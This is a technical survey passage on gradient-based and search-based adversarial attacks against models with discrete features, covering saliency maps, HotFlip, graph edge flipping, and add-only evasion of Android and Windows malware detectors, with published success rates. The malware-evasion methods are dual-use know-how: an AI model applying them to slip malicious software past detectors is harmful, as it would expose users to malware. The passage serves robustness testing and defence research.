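Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wanted to make a network choose a particular wrong class while changing as few features as possible. They used the Jacobian, a table with the derivative of every class output with respect to every feature, instead of the loss gradient, which combines the effects on all classes in one number per feature.

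For target class t and feature i, let α_i be the derivative of the target's output and β_i the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The adversarial saliency map for increasing a feature is

S_i = 0 if α_i < 0 or β_i > 0, and S_i = α_i·|β_i| otherwise.

The map gives a feature a high value only if increasing that feature raises the target's output and lowers the sum of the other outputs. A second map, with the inequalities reversed, shows which features to decrease.

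When the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, any increase in the target's probability lowers the total for the other classes by the same amount, so β_i = −α_i. The map is then α_i² wherever α_i is positive, which ranks those features by the target's gradient. Papernot and colleagues took their derivatives one layer earlier because the final conversion to probabilities produced extreme values. At that layer, a feature can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other, and very few pixels meet both.

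They therefore searched for pairs of pixels. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but their values sum to α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a value of about 26.6.

The attack applied greedy flipping to continuous features. Although a pixel can change gradually, the attack set each chosen pixel to its maximum and removed it from the search. Smaller changes would have required changing more pixels.

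Papernot and colleagues tested a standard network for handwritten digits on 30,000 MNIST images. They tried to make it classify each image as each of the nine other digits, which made 270,000 attempts. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels. It succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Decreasing pixel values instead of increasing them worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that removing ink also removes information the network needs to recognise the target digit.

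Another test checked whether people still saw the original digit. Participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. The limit used in the attack is therefore about as high as it could reasonably be.

Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per image for the attack, while the survey *Adversarial Examples* calls it very slow. The attack compares pairs of features at each step, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs, which is manageable, but a record with half a million features has more than 100 billion. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduced more flexible variants, including one without a fixed target class.

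### Features that can be added but not removed

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) adapts the saliency-map attack to binary records. Its data set, DREBIN, describes 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Each app is a row of 545,333 zeros and ones, each recording whether the app has a particular feature, such as a permission. The average malicious app has only 62 of these features.

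Removing a feature might stop an app from working, so the researchers allowed only additions. The added features had to come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. They allowed at most 20 additions, about a third of the number of features an average malicious app already has.

An add-only constraint simplifies the search because every candidate has the value 0, so its flip score is its gradient entry. With two output classes, the researchers used the derivative of the "benign" probability to choose one feature at a time. They recomputed the derivatives after each addition and stopped if no permitted feature had a positive derivative.

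Across networks of different sizes, the attack caused 35% to 84% of correctly detected malware to be misclassified. The paper's text gives the lower end as 50%, but three networks in its results table are below that. The average number of features added ranged from 10.5 to 17.8. Networks trained on a higher proportion of malware generally resisted the attack better.

Grosse and colleagues then tried to make the networks more robust by reducing the number of features. The worst result came from a network trained only on manifest features, whose misclassification rate rose from about 62% to 99%. All of this network's features were of a kind the attacker could add. A tester should therefore check how much of a model's accuracy depends on features inside the feasible set.

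The researchers measured these rates on feature vectors and on networks they built themselves, since they knew of no public malware detector based on a neural network. The rates are also lower bounds for those networks, because a greedy search can miss a combination of 20 additions that would succeed.

An add-only rule does not work for one-hot categories, because choosing a new category always removes the old one. Under the rule, the loan applicant could add a new guarantor but not remove a past default, and the model would pass the test.

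### HotFlip and beam search

The score g_q − g_p comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to change characters in text. Each character is a one-hot row over the alphabet. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give a score for every possible replacement at every position. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible replacements, and computing the exact loss for each would take a separate forward pass.

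HotFlip also scores insertions and deletions. Inserting a character shifts the rest of the word to the right, so the score is a sum over the flips at all the positions that change. An operation of N flips has length √(2N), and Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the score by this length so that operations don't score higher merely because they change more characters. In their experiments, the attack chose a simple flip about 80% of the time.

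A greedy search keeps the best first flip even if another would have led to a better pair of flips. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the b best sequences of flips at every step, then extending each one and scoring the extensions with a fresh gradient. The score of a sequence is the sum of its flip scores, each computed at the input on which that flip was made. Searching for up to r flips takes on the order of b·r forward passes and as many backward passes.

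The main experiment used a character-level network that sorts news articles into four topics. The attack kept 10 candidate sequences and could change up to 10% of the characters. It accepted a change only if the new word was not in the vocabulary, because turning one real word into another is more likely to change the meaning. Changing only the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the network's label for an article about Soweto from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95%).

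Beam search fooled the network on more than 90% of the articles even when the wrong answer had to reach a confidence of 0.9. Greedy search did less well, especially when the required confidence was high. At a required confidence of 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. The changes barely affected people, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

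Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained networks on several kinds of altered text and attacked them with the full beam search, without a confidence requirement.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

A faster but weaker method generated the training examples by computing the gradient once and making all the best flips together. This helps to explain why attacks still succeeded 69% of the time after training. HotFlip examples gave a larger gain than embedding noise, which fits the fact that they trained the network on changes that could occur in real text.

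Words were much harder to attack than characters. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes its meaning, so a different prediction would be correct. The researchers therefore required the original and replacement words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they left common function words unchanged. With one or two flips under these constraints, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the correctly classified reviews. The gradient score was the same as for characters, but far fewer flips were allowed, so a low success rate can reflect strict constraints as much as a robust model.

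*White-to-Black* (2019) points out that HotFlip starts from scratch on every text. The paper trains a second model on HotFlip's output to produce the changes directly.

The score is still used in *MUGEN* (2026), a method for altering graph data so that models cannot learn from it. *MUGEN* ranks category changes by g_q − g_p, then computes the exact objective for a short list. It can also replace an earlier flip with a different one, which a plain greedy search cannot do. The prompt search in *ADAPT* likewise uses the gradient to narrow the choice of words, then a forward pass to pick the best.

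Other methods use the gradient only to choose which feature to change. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one for tabular data, OMPGS, that selects the feature with the largest gradient and then searches among its values. This avoids relying on the gradient to rank the replacement values but requires extra model runs.

### The best solution for a linear model

If a model's score is linear, the tester can find the best set of changes directly. Write w_j for the amount by which raising feature j by 1 moves the score towards the wrong answer. Each feature has a lower limit l_j and an upper limit u_j, and the tester may change at most k features. The problem is to maximise

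w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d, subject to l_j ≤ x_j + δ_j ≤ u_j and at most k non-zero δ_j.

As with the sign step, the tester can maximise each term on its own, by moving the feature to whichever limit the sign of w_j favours. The best gain from feature j is

G_j = w_j(u_j − x_j) if w_j > 0, and G_j = |w_j|(x_j − l_j) if w_j < 0.

The features do not affect one another's gains, so the total gain for any set of features is at most the sum of their G_j. The best strategy is therefore to calculate every G_j and move the features with the k largest positive ones to their limits.

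If a binary feature's limits are 0 and 1, its gain is its flip score when that score is positive, and zero otherwise. The rule is then to make the k best flips. If the limits are x_j − e and x_j + e and k equals the number of features, the rule gives the sign step. A category counts as one feature whose gain is the largest w_q − w_p.

Greedy flipping finds the best set of flips for a linear model using a single gradient, as long as no constraint links the features. For a neural network, the same calculation finds the best flips only for the model's linear approximation at the current input.

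The limits on how far each feature may change can matter more than the weights. If the loan applicant's debt ratio may change by at most 0.1, moving it to its limit lowers z by 0.2. If it may take any value from 0 to 1, the same rule moves it from 0.5 to 0, which lowers z by 1 and reverses the decision without any other change.

### The same rule on graphs

*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to graph neural networks. These models classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's own features and those of its neighbours. Changing one node's features can therefore alter the predictions for other nodes. The attacker must choose which nodes to change as well as which features.

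The GAIM attack does not use the target's parameters. The researchers train a linear surrogate, a graph network without the usual nonlinear steps, and transfer the resulting changes to the target. For node i and its neighbour j, the weight of feature f is

ω_f = a_ij(w_fc − w_fp),

where a_ij is the strength with which features pass from i to j, p is the current label and c is a wrong one. The attack moves features to their limits and keeps the largest gains, up to the feature budget. If the surrogate then prefers label c, neighbour j counts as affected.

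This gives a separate set of changes for each neighbour. GAIM combines the most common changes among those that lead to the same wrong label, because changes that push towards different labels could cancel out. It then selects the nodes that affect the most neighbours. Yang and colleagues call the feature problem a linear programme, although a cap on the number of changes is not strictly a linear constraint. Choosing the largest gains still solves the problem exactly because the features contribute separately.

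The same formula applies to binary features, since their limits are 0 and 1 and the best value is always one of the two. It also applies to continuous features, with their own limits.

On Cora, a citation network with 2,485 nodes and 1,433 binary features, the attack changed 1% of the nodes (about 25) and flipped at most 2% of the features of each (up to 28). The researchers excluded the 10% of nodes with the most links, which an attacker would find harder to alter. The attack lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 86.3% to 67.6%, averaged over 20 runs, while the best competing method lowered it to 80.0%.

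GAIM was not the strongest attack in every case. Against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, it reduced accuracy on Cora to 61.2%, while three older methods reduced it to between 52.7% and 54.4%.

On Reddit, a graph with 232,965 nodes and continuous features, the attack changed 0.1% of the nodes and 5% of their features. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 73.1%, while no competing method brought it below 92.4%. The features are embeddings with no natural range, so Yang and colleagues limited all of them to the range between the smallest and largest values in the whole dataset. The attack could therefore give a feature that normally varies within a narrow band a value seen only in other features.

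The researchers suggest that these wide limits explain the large effect. The competing methods moved their chosen features by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of nodes. The Cora result is better evidence for the method because a binary feature cannot move beyond 0 or 1. A tester who uses the rule on continuous features should set each feature's limits from its observed range and report them with the result.

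### A few flips compared with one sign step

The first-order estimate also allows a comparison between flips and a sign step. Let m be the average size of the gradient entries across d continuous features and T the average of the k best flip scores. The predicted gains are

e·d·m for the sign step and k·T for the flips,

so the flips have the larger predicted gain when k is greater than e·d·m/T.

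With 784 features, e = 0.01 and T equal to m, it takes eight flips to overtake the sign step. If the best flips score ten times the average, it takes only one. At e = 0.25, it takes 197 flips in the first case and 20 in the second. Flips therefore do better relative to a sign step when a few features dominate the model than when influence is spread over many.

The result is different if both changes must have the same Euclidean length. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the fact that, for binary features, the square of this length equals the number of flips. Eight flips therefore have a length of √8, or about 2.8. A sign step over 784 features reaches that length at e ≈ 0.1. If all the gradient entries are equal in size, the sign step's predicted gain is about ten times that of the eight flips. Spreading the change over many features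 is more efficient by this measure, but it isn't possible with binary features because they can't change by a fraction.

For the loan applicant, a sign step lowers z by 3.5e. Changing category A to C lowers z by 1.4, as much as a sign step with e = 0.4. The model passes the test with a sign step of e = 0.1 but fails it with one unrestricted flip. Which result matters more depends on whether an applicant can misstate a category more easily than a debt ratio and an income.

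## When the gradient misjudges a flip

The flip scores ranked the loan applicant's four flips correctly because that model's score is linear. A neural network offers no such assurance.

Let F be the quantity the tester wants to raise, such as the loss. For a binary feature at 0, the exact effect of a flip is the slope added up over the whole move:

F(1) − F(0) = ∫₀¹ F′(t) dt.

The flip score uses F′(0), the slope at the starting point, instead of the integral. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the slope is constant.

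Take F(x) = s(10x − 5), where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The slope at x = 0 is about 0.066, but flipping x from 0 to 1 raises F from 0.007 to 0.993, a change of about 0.987. The flip score is therefore about 15 times too low. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and rises mostly around x = 0.5, a value no valid input can have.

The gradient can also overestimate the effect of a flip. The function s(10y) has a slope of 2.5 at y = 0, but flipping y raises it by only 0.5. If a model's output were the sum of the two functions, the gradient would rank y far above x, although flipping x has twice the effect. The gradient can even have the wrong sign. The slope of x − 2x² at 0 is 1, but flipping x lowers the function from 0 to −1.

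*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with ReLU, the function max(0, x) found in many neural networks. At x = 0 the computed gradient is 0, although flipping x to 1 raises the output by 1. A greedy search that considers only positive scores would never try this flip.

### Flips that depend on each other

The function F = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 when both features are 0. Flipping either one alone leaves it at 0, but flipping both raises it to 1. The gradient at the start is zero, so a greedy search stops immediately. Running the model on each flip separately would not help either, because F would still be 0.

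The interaction between two flips measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

I = F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0).

The first-order estimate assumes that I is zero for every pair. In this example it is 1. For x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ it is −2, because each flip alone adds 1 but the two together add 0. A tester who computed the scores once and made both flips would gain nothing. Recomputing the gradient after the first flip prevents this mistake, because the other flip's score is then −1.

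### Nettack and the edges of a graph

Much of the evidence on these errors comes from graphs. An edge between two nodes is a binary feature, and a flip adds or removes it.

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced Nettack, an attack that computes the effect of each edge flip exactly. To reduce the computation, Nettack works on a surrogate, a two-layer graph convolutional network without its nonlinear step. A node's output then depends only on nodes up to two links away, and a formula updates each affected entry in constant time after a flip. Nettack uses these effects to search greedily for flips that favour a wrong class, excluding any that would noticeably change how links are distributed across the graph.

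Even without the nonlinear step, the surrogate is not linear in the edges. Each layer passes information along them, so the output contains products of edge values. Suppose an edge with value a contributes a². At a = 0 the slope is 0, but adding the edge raises the output by 1. At a = 1 the slope is 2, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 1. Node features enter the surrogate only once, so for a given wrong class the gradient predicts the effect of a feature flip exactly. Nettack uses the gradient for those flips.

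*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) helps locate the error. If each layer of a linear network has its own copy of every edge, the gradient for one copy equals the effect of removing that copy, but a real flip changes all the copies at once.

Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with a version of the fast gradient sign method that kept the edges binary, and with an attack that added random edges to nodes of other classes. They used two citation networks and a network of political blogs, Polblogs. For each of five random data splits, they attacked 40 nodes, including the ten that the surrogate classified most clearly and the ten least clearly, then retrained the target network on the altered graph. The table gives the share of attacked nodes that a graph convolutional network still classified correctly.

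| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient sign | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |

Choosing edges by gradient worked almost as well as exact scoring on the citation networks, but on Polblogs it did slightly less damage than choosing them at random. When Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in loss, the two often didn't match, and in some plots they even differed in sign.

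Nettack can also change node features, which may account for part of its small lead on the citation networks. Polblogs has no node features, so the large gap there is better evidence about edge flips. Nettack's scores are exact only for the surrogate, but the changes it chose still misled the retrained networks.

### Averaging the gradient along the path

A tester can reduce the error by averaging the slope at several points between 0 and 1. For s(10x − 5), the average slope at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 is 0.980, close to the true change of 0.987.

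Wu and colleagues scored edge flips with integrated gradients, a technique for explaining a model's predictions. Each path they used changes all the edges together. The path for additions runs between the current graph and one with every possible edge, and the path for removals runs between an empty graph and the current one. A single set of gradient computations along each path scores every possible flip of that kind.

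These scores do not measure the effect of flipping one edge while the others stay fixed, which can be an advantage. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the slope along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, so each feature gets a score of 0.5 and the search finds the pair. However, a graph with every possible edge is very unlike the original, and slopes measured near it may have little to do with the effect of a single flip.

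Wu and colleagues applied the idea to the fast gradient sign method and to the saliency-map attack. They tested the saliency-map version, IG-JSMA, on 100 random nodes from each of three graphs. The ordinary saliency-map attack left 4% to 6% of the nodes correctly classified and IG-JSMA left 0% to 1%, a difference of three to five nodes per graph.

In another test on 40 nodes from each citation network, attacks using plain gradients, integrated gradients or Nettack's exact scores each left at most two nodes correctly classified, so the test was too easy to separate the methods by success rate. The classification margin, the probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest other class, showed a modest advantage for integrated gradients. On Cora-ML it averaged −0.897 after IG-JSMA and −0.828 after the plain-gradient version.

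Wu and colleagues also removed the edges around one node, one at a time, and recorded how the prediction changed. Most removals had little effect, yet the plain gradient gave almost every edge some importance. Integrated gradients with 20 steps came much closer to the removal results, but the comparison was visual and covered only that node.

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* that integrated gradients suit graphs poorly because they assume continuous data. Their graph-based version was better at highlighting important features on three real graphs. These results cast doubt on the choice of integration path, but they don't show that another path would produce stronger attacks, because the study tested only explanations.

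### The gradient over a single edge flip

In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) change one edge's value from 0 to 1 and keep the rest of the graph fixed. The average slope along this path approximates the effect of the flip. In their plots of four edges, the slope at the starting point was too high for three and too low for the fourth.

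Their attack, AtkSE, works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the current graph and compute the gradient for every possible edge.
2. Discard edges whose gradient has the wrong sign for a flip, and keep the 64 with the largest gradients.
3. Compute the slope for each of these at steps of 0.2 and take the average.
4. Flip the edge with the best average, then start again.

With a budget of 5% of the edges, AtkSE reduced a graph convolutional network's accuracy on Polblogs to 71.5%. The best earlier method, Meta-Self, which uses the gradient at the starting point, reduced it to 75.8%. AtkSE was stronger in seven of eight comparisons across four graphs and two kinds of network, usually by about two percentage points or less.

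Only part of this gain came from averaging along the path. When Liu and colleagues removed the averaging and the shortlist but kept their other improvements, accuracy under attack rose by 0.8 points on average, with changes ranging from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 2.0. Removing a step that combines gradients from successive surrogates raised it by 0.9 points on average.

The gradient can also misjudge a flip because it depends on the surrogate model's random starting weights. In one experiment, researchers retrained a surrogate 500 times from different starting weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. The more damaging edge had the larger gradient on average, about 0.007 against 0.004, but the ranges overlapped, so a single surrogate could rank the two in the wrong order.

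The shortlist limits what the averaging can correct. An edge that behaves like s(10x − 5) has a small gradient at the start and may miss the shortlist. An edge whose gradient has the wrong sign will always be left out. The small gain in these experiments is therefore only weak evidence that the starting gradient is nearly always good enough.

Averaging also takes more computation than necessary to evaluate one flip, because a single run of the model on the flipped input gives the flip's exact effect. It saves work only when one gradient computation serves many flips. Liu and colleagues processed 16 edges at a time, so 64 edges at five points each took 20 gradient computations instead of 64 model runs. This relies on the edges in a batch having little effect on one another.

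### Recent tests and the continued use of gradients

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of error on graphs. For some edges, the gradient predicted that a flip would lower the loss, but the flip raised it. For some pairs of edges, flipping either one alone lowered the loss, but flipping both raised it.

Their attack uses a genetic search instead of gradients. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) had already tried this method on graphs in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. The search keeps a collection of candidate sets of flips and runs the model on each one. It then combines parts of the best sets, replaces some flips at random and repeats the process.

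In one experiment, Akhondzadeh and colleagues tried to change the prediction for individual nodes with up to ten flips. The leading gradient attack, PRBCD, did better than EvA with one flip, but EvA did better with two or more. On the CoraML graph, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on 2. Both attacks used the same type of loss, so the loss does not explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to interactions between flips, which is plausible, but PRBCD also treats edges as continuous during its search, which may have caused some of its failures.

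They add that a greedy search can find the best solution for budgets of up to two flips. This is not true in general; max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is a counterexample.

On average, EvA also lowered accuracy across whole graphs by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. This result is weaker evidence about gradients, because EvA minimises accuracy directly while gradient attacks need a smooth substitute for it. With a 5% budget on CoraML, making accuracy the objective of a basic genetic search lowered the resulting accuracy from 78.86% to 54.02%. Better random changes lowered it only slightly further, to 52.95%.

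Papers from 2026 still rely on the first-order estimate. *ATEX-CF* (2026), a method for explaining graph predictions, treats the edges with the largest gradients as the most effective ones to attack, on the grounds that a small change to such an edge has a big effect. But an edge is either present or absent, so it can't change by a small amount. Ranking candidate edges by gradient is still reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the top-ranked edge is the most effective one to flip.

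*The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes an attack on a network's confidence that must not change its predicted labels. The attack uses the first-order estimate to predict whether an edge flip would let the second most likely class overtake the first. This check can fail because the estimate is wrong or because a third class overtakes both. Running the model after applying the chosen flip would detect either problem.

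### Remedies and their costs

Running the model on every flip in a shortlist, as *MUGEN* does, is usually the remedy that takes the least computation. With 20 candidates, this corrects their ranking and takes 20 model runs for each flip made. If only 100 flips are possible, the tester can run the model on all of them without using the gradient. If there are many more, adding some random flips to the shortlist can catch good ones that the gradient scored too low.

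Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, tested a shortlist that also accounts for interactions between replacements. Their method uses the gradient to choose five words in a text, then runs the model on every combination of permitted replacements for those words. They compared it with a gradient-only method and with a greedy search that runs the model to evaluate one replacement at a time. All three methods attacked a convolutional network and could replace up to 20% of the words.

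| Method | Fake news | Spam email | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy, exact evaluation | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient shortlist, exact combinations | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The combined method took about a quarter as long as the exact greedy search, or slightly less. Part of its advantage may come from noise in the test, because the network randomly switched off 5% of its units even when making predictions. Lei and colleagues note that this noise could hide the effect of a single word. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using the gradient alone than for testing words in groups of five.

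The number of combinations grows quickly. Five words with three replacements each give 1,024 combinations if each word can also stay unchanged. With 15 replacements each, there are more than a million.

Beam search is a compromise between greedy and exhaustive search. With 100 binary features, a budget of five flips and ten sequences kept at each step, exact scoring takes about 4,000 model runs. Like greedy search, beam search relies on a single flip showing some progress. If only one pair of features has any effect, and only when both are flipped, all the first flips tie. A beam that keeps ten of them at random has a 19% chance of including at least one from the pair.

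Testing every pair of flips is certain to find any pair that changes the model's prediction. One hundred binary features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. If a model can score 10,000 records a second, the pairs take half a second and the sets of three take 16 seconds. All 75 million sets of five would take about two hours, which is feasible for one important record but not for a whole test set.

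When the number of combinations is small, the tester should try them all. The loan model's discrete features have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. If no permitted combination changes the decision, the tester has proved that no permitted set of flips can change it for that applicant while the continuous features stay fixed.

All of this takes far more computation if the attack alters training data, because the tester may have to retrain the surrogate after every flip. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Everything Perturbed All at Once* by treating the edges as continuous and adjusting them together. They report nearly the same attack strength as the best one-edge-at-a-time methods, with six times less training time and 11 times less GPU memory.

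### When a greedy search is close to the best

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, even for some convex models, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. If the flips have diminishing returns, a greedy search can still guarantee a result within a known factor of the best one.

Let f(S) be the highest output for the target class that the tester can reach by changing only the features in the set S. The function f is submodular if adding a feature j to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

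f(X ∪ {j}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {j}) − f(Y) whenever X is part of Y.

Adding features to S cannot lower f, because the tester may leave them unchanged. For a submodular function with this property, a greedy search with a budget of k features achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

At any point in the search, let R be the gap between the current value and the best value possible with k features. Adding all the features of the best set would close this gap. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least R, so at least one of them gains R/k or more. The greedy choice gains at least as much, which leaves a gap of at most (1 − 1/k)R. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size, which is always below 1/e. With five flips this fraction is 0.33, so the search achieves at least 67% of the best gain.

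Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two simplified text classifiers:

- A convolutional network without dropout or a final conversion to probabilities. Its windows of words must not overlap, its final weights must not be negative, and no permitted replacement may lower the response of any filter.
- A recurrent network, which reads words in order and carries a hidden state forward. The state must be a single number, the weights on the state and the output must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases.

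In the convolutional network, each filter keeps only its strongest response to the text. After one replacement produces a strong response, a second adds only the amount by which its own response exceeds the first. This argument would fail if a replacement could raise some filters' responses and lower others.

The condition on the recurrent network excludes ReLU because its slope rises from 0 to 1. The same rise makes a greedy search fail on max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where flipping x₂ adds nothing before x₁ is flipped and adds 1 afterwards. The networks in the experiments did not meet the conditions, since one used dropout and the other was a recurrent network with 512 hidden units.

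The guarantee also applies only to a search that evaluates f exactly. A search that uses flip scores instead may miss the feature that gains R/k.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the size of the gain, not whether the model's answer changes. Suppose the best set of flips would raise the target class's score from 0.1 to 0.7, and the decision changes at 0.5. A greedy search is guaranteed to reach only about 0.48, so it could fail to change the answer on an input where a better search would succeed.

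## Relaxing discrete features and rounding back

A greedy search flips one discrete feature at a time, whereas relaxation lets the tester change all of them together by treating each as if it could also take values between the permitted ones. A binary feature can then be 0.3, and a category can be a mixture of A and C. The tester can take gradient steps as with continuous features, but the resulting input usually cannot exist and has to be rounded back to permitted values. An attack that worked on the relaxed input may fail after rounding.

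### What rounding does to sign steps

The loan applicant has a past default (a = 1) and no guarantor (c = 0). The loss gradient is negative for a and positive for c, so a sign step of 0.1 takes a to 0.9 and c to 0.1. Rounding to the nearest whole number returns them to 1 and 0, so the step has no effect.

After six such steps, a is 0.4 and c is 0.6, and both flip at the same time. Removing the default alone would have reversed the decision, and it has the higher flip score (0.265 against 0.199). The sign steps lose this ranking because they move both features at the same rate.

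If the category may change too, three steps take a to 0.7, c to 0.3 and the category row to (0.7, 0, 0.3). The score falls to −0.14 and the model accepts the application. Rounding then restores every original value, and the score returns to 0.7. The attack succeeded only on fractional values that no real applicant could have, since a past default or a guarantor is either present or absent.

Steps along the raw gradient keep the sizes of its entries, but rounding can still distort the order of the flips. A binary feature flips once it has moved by 0.5, while a category changes only when the new entry overtakes the old one, which starts 1 higher. In the loan model, the default therefore flips before the category, even though changing A to C has the highest flip score, 0.465. Halving the step size for binary features restores the right order.

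### Four methods for binary features

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared two rounding schemes with two methods that never leave the valid inputs. Its framework, SLEIPNIR, trains malware detectors on altered malware. It represents each Windows program file as 22,761 zeros and ones, which record whether the file contains particular API calls. As in Grosse and colleagues' work, the attack may add features but not remove them, so each method sets any feature that was originally 1 back to 1.

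The four methods are:

1. Sign steps with fixed rounding. Move every feature by 0.02 in the direction of its gradient's sign, keep it between 0 and 1, and repeat 50 times. Then set every feature above a fixed threshold to 1 and the rest to 0.
2. Sign steps with random rounding. Take the same steps, but draw a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature. A feature at 0.3 then becomes 1 with probability 0.3.
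3. Multi-bit gradient ascent. At each of 50 steps, flip every feature whose flip score is at least ‖g‖₂/√d, which is the root mean square of the gradient entries.
4. Single-bit ascent. At each of 50 steps, flip only the feature with the highest flip score.

The two rounding methods keep either the rounded input or the original, whichever has the higher loss. The other two methods keep the input with the highest loss of all those they visited. Fifty steps of 0.02 add up to 1, just enough to take a feature from 0 to 1.

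Multi-bit ascent preserves some of the ranking that sign steps lose. When both of the loan applicant's binary features are allowed to change, the root mean square of their flip scores is 0.234. The default's score is above this value and the guarantor's is below it, so multi-bit ascent flips only the default.

The three-step attack that failed with fixed rounding can succeed with random rounding. Each of the three flips has a probability of 0.3. The model accepts the application if the default disappears or the category becomes C, so a single draw succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. The probability that at least one of ten draws succeeds is 99.9%. A tester can therefore draw repeatedly and keep the best result that fits the flip budget.

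For a categorical feature, each draw must choose one category for the whole row. Using a separate threshold for each column of (0.7, 0, 0.3) would produce an invalid row in 42% of draws, with either two 1s or none. This problem doesn't arise in SLEIPNIR because all its features are binary.

### Results on malware

Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign files and kept a fifth of each for testing. They trained one network on unaltered files, one with each of the four methods, and one with Grosse and colleagues' attack. They then ran every attack against every network. The table gives the share of malicious test files that each network labelled benign.

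| Network trained with | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Multi-bit | Single-bit | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Random rounding | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Multi-bit | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
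| Single-bit | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse and colleagues | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

Every network withstood the attack used in its own training, but this did not reliably predict how well it withstood the others. The network trained with fixed rounding missed 6.4% of malware with or without a fixed-rounding attack, but 99.2% under Grosse and colleagues' attack. The network trained with random rounding had the best overall protection, missing 5.9% to 7.0% under the four methods and 35.0% under Grosse and colleagues' attack.

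The researchers attribute this to variety, since random rounding showed the network about four times as many distinct malicious examples as ordinary training did. It also made the network more likely to flag files in general, raising the share of benign files wrongly flagged from 8.2% to 11.8%. Overall accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.3%.

The top row is weaker evidence about which attack is best, because the methods may change very different numbers of features. Single-bit ascent can add at most 50 API calls. The sign-step methods have no such limit, and any absent feature whose gradient stays positive for all 50 steps ends at 1. If this happened to a tenth of the features, the attack would add more than 2,000 calls. The paper does not report how many features each attack changed.

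### Why single-bit ascent may stall

The different limits do not fully explain the 41.7%, because Grosse and colleagues' attack also adds features one at a time and reached 99.7%. Another cause may be the printed rule for single-bit ascent, which chooses the feature with the highest flip score, even if the attack may not remove that feature. If that feature is an API call already in the file, the rule removes the call and the add-only constraint restores it. The input and its gradient are then unchanged, so every remaining step repeats the same choice.

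The loan applicant example shows the effect when the attack can only add features and the category is fixed. Flipping the default has the highest score, but the attack is not allowed to remove it. The search tries to remove it at every step, so it never adds the guarantor.

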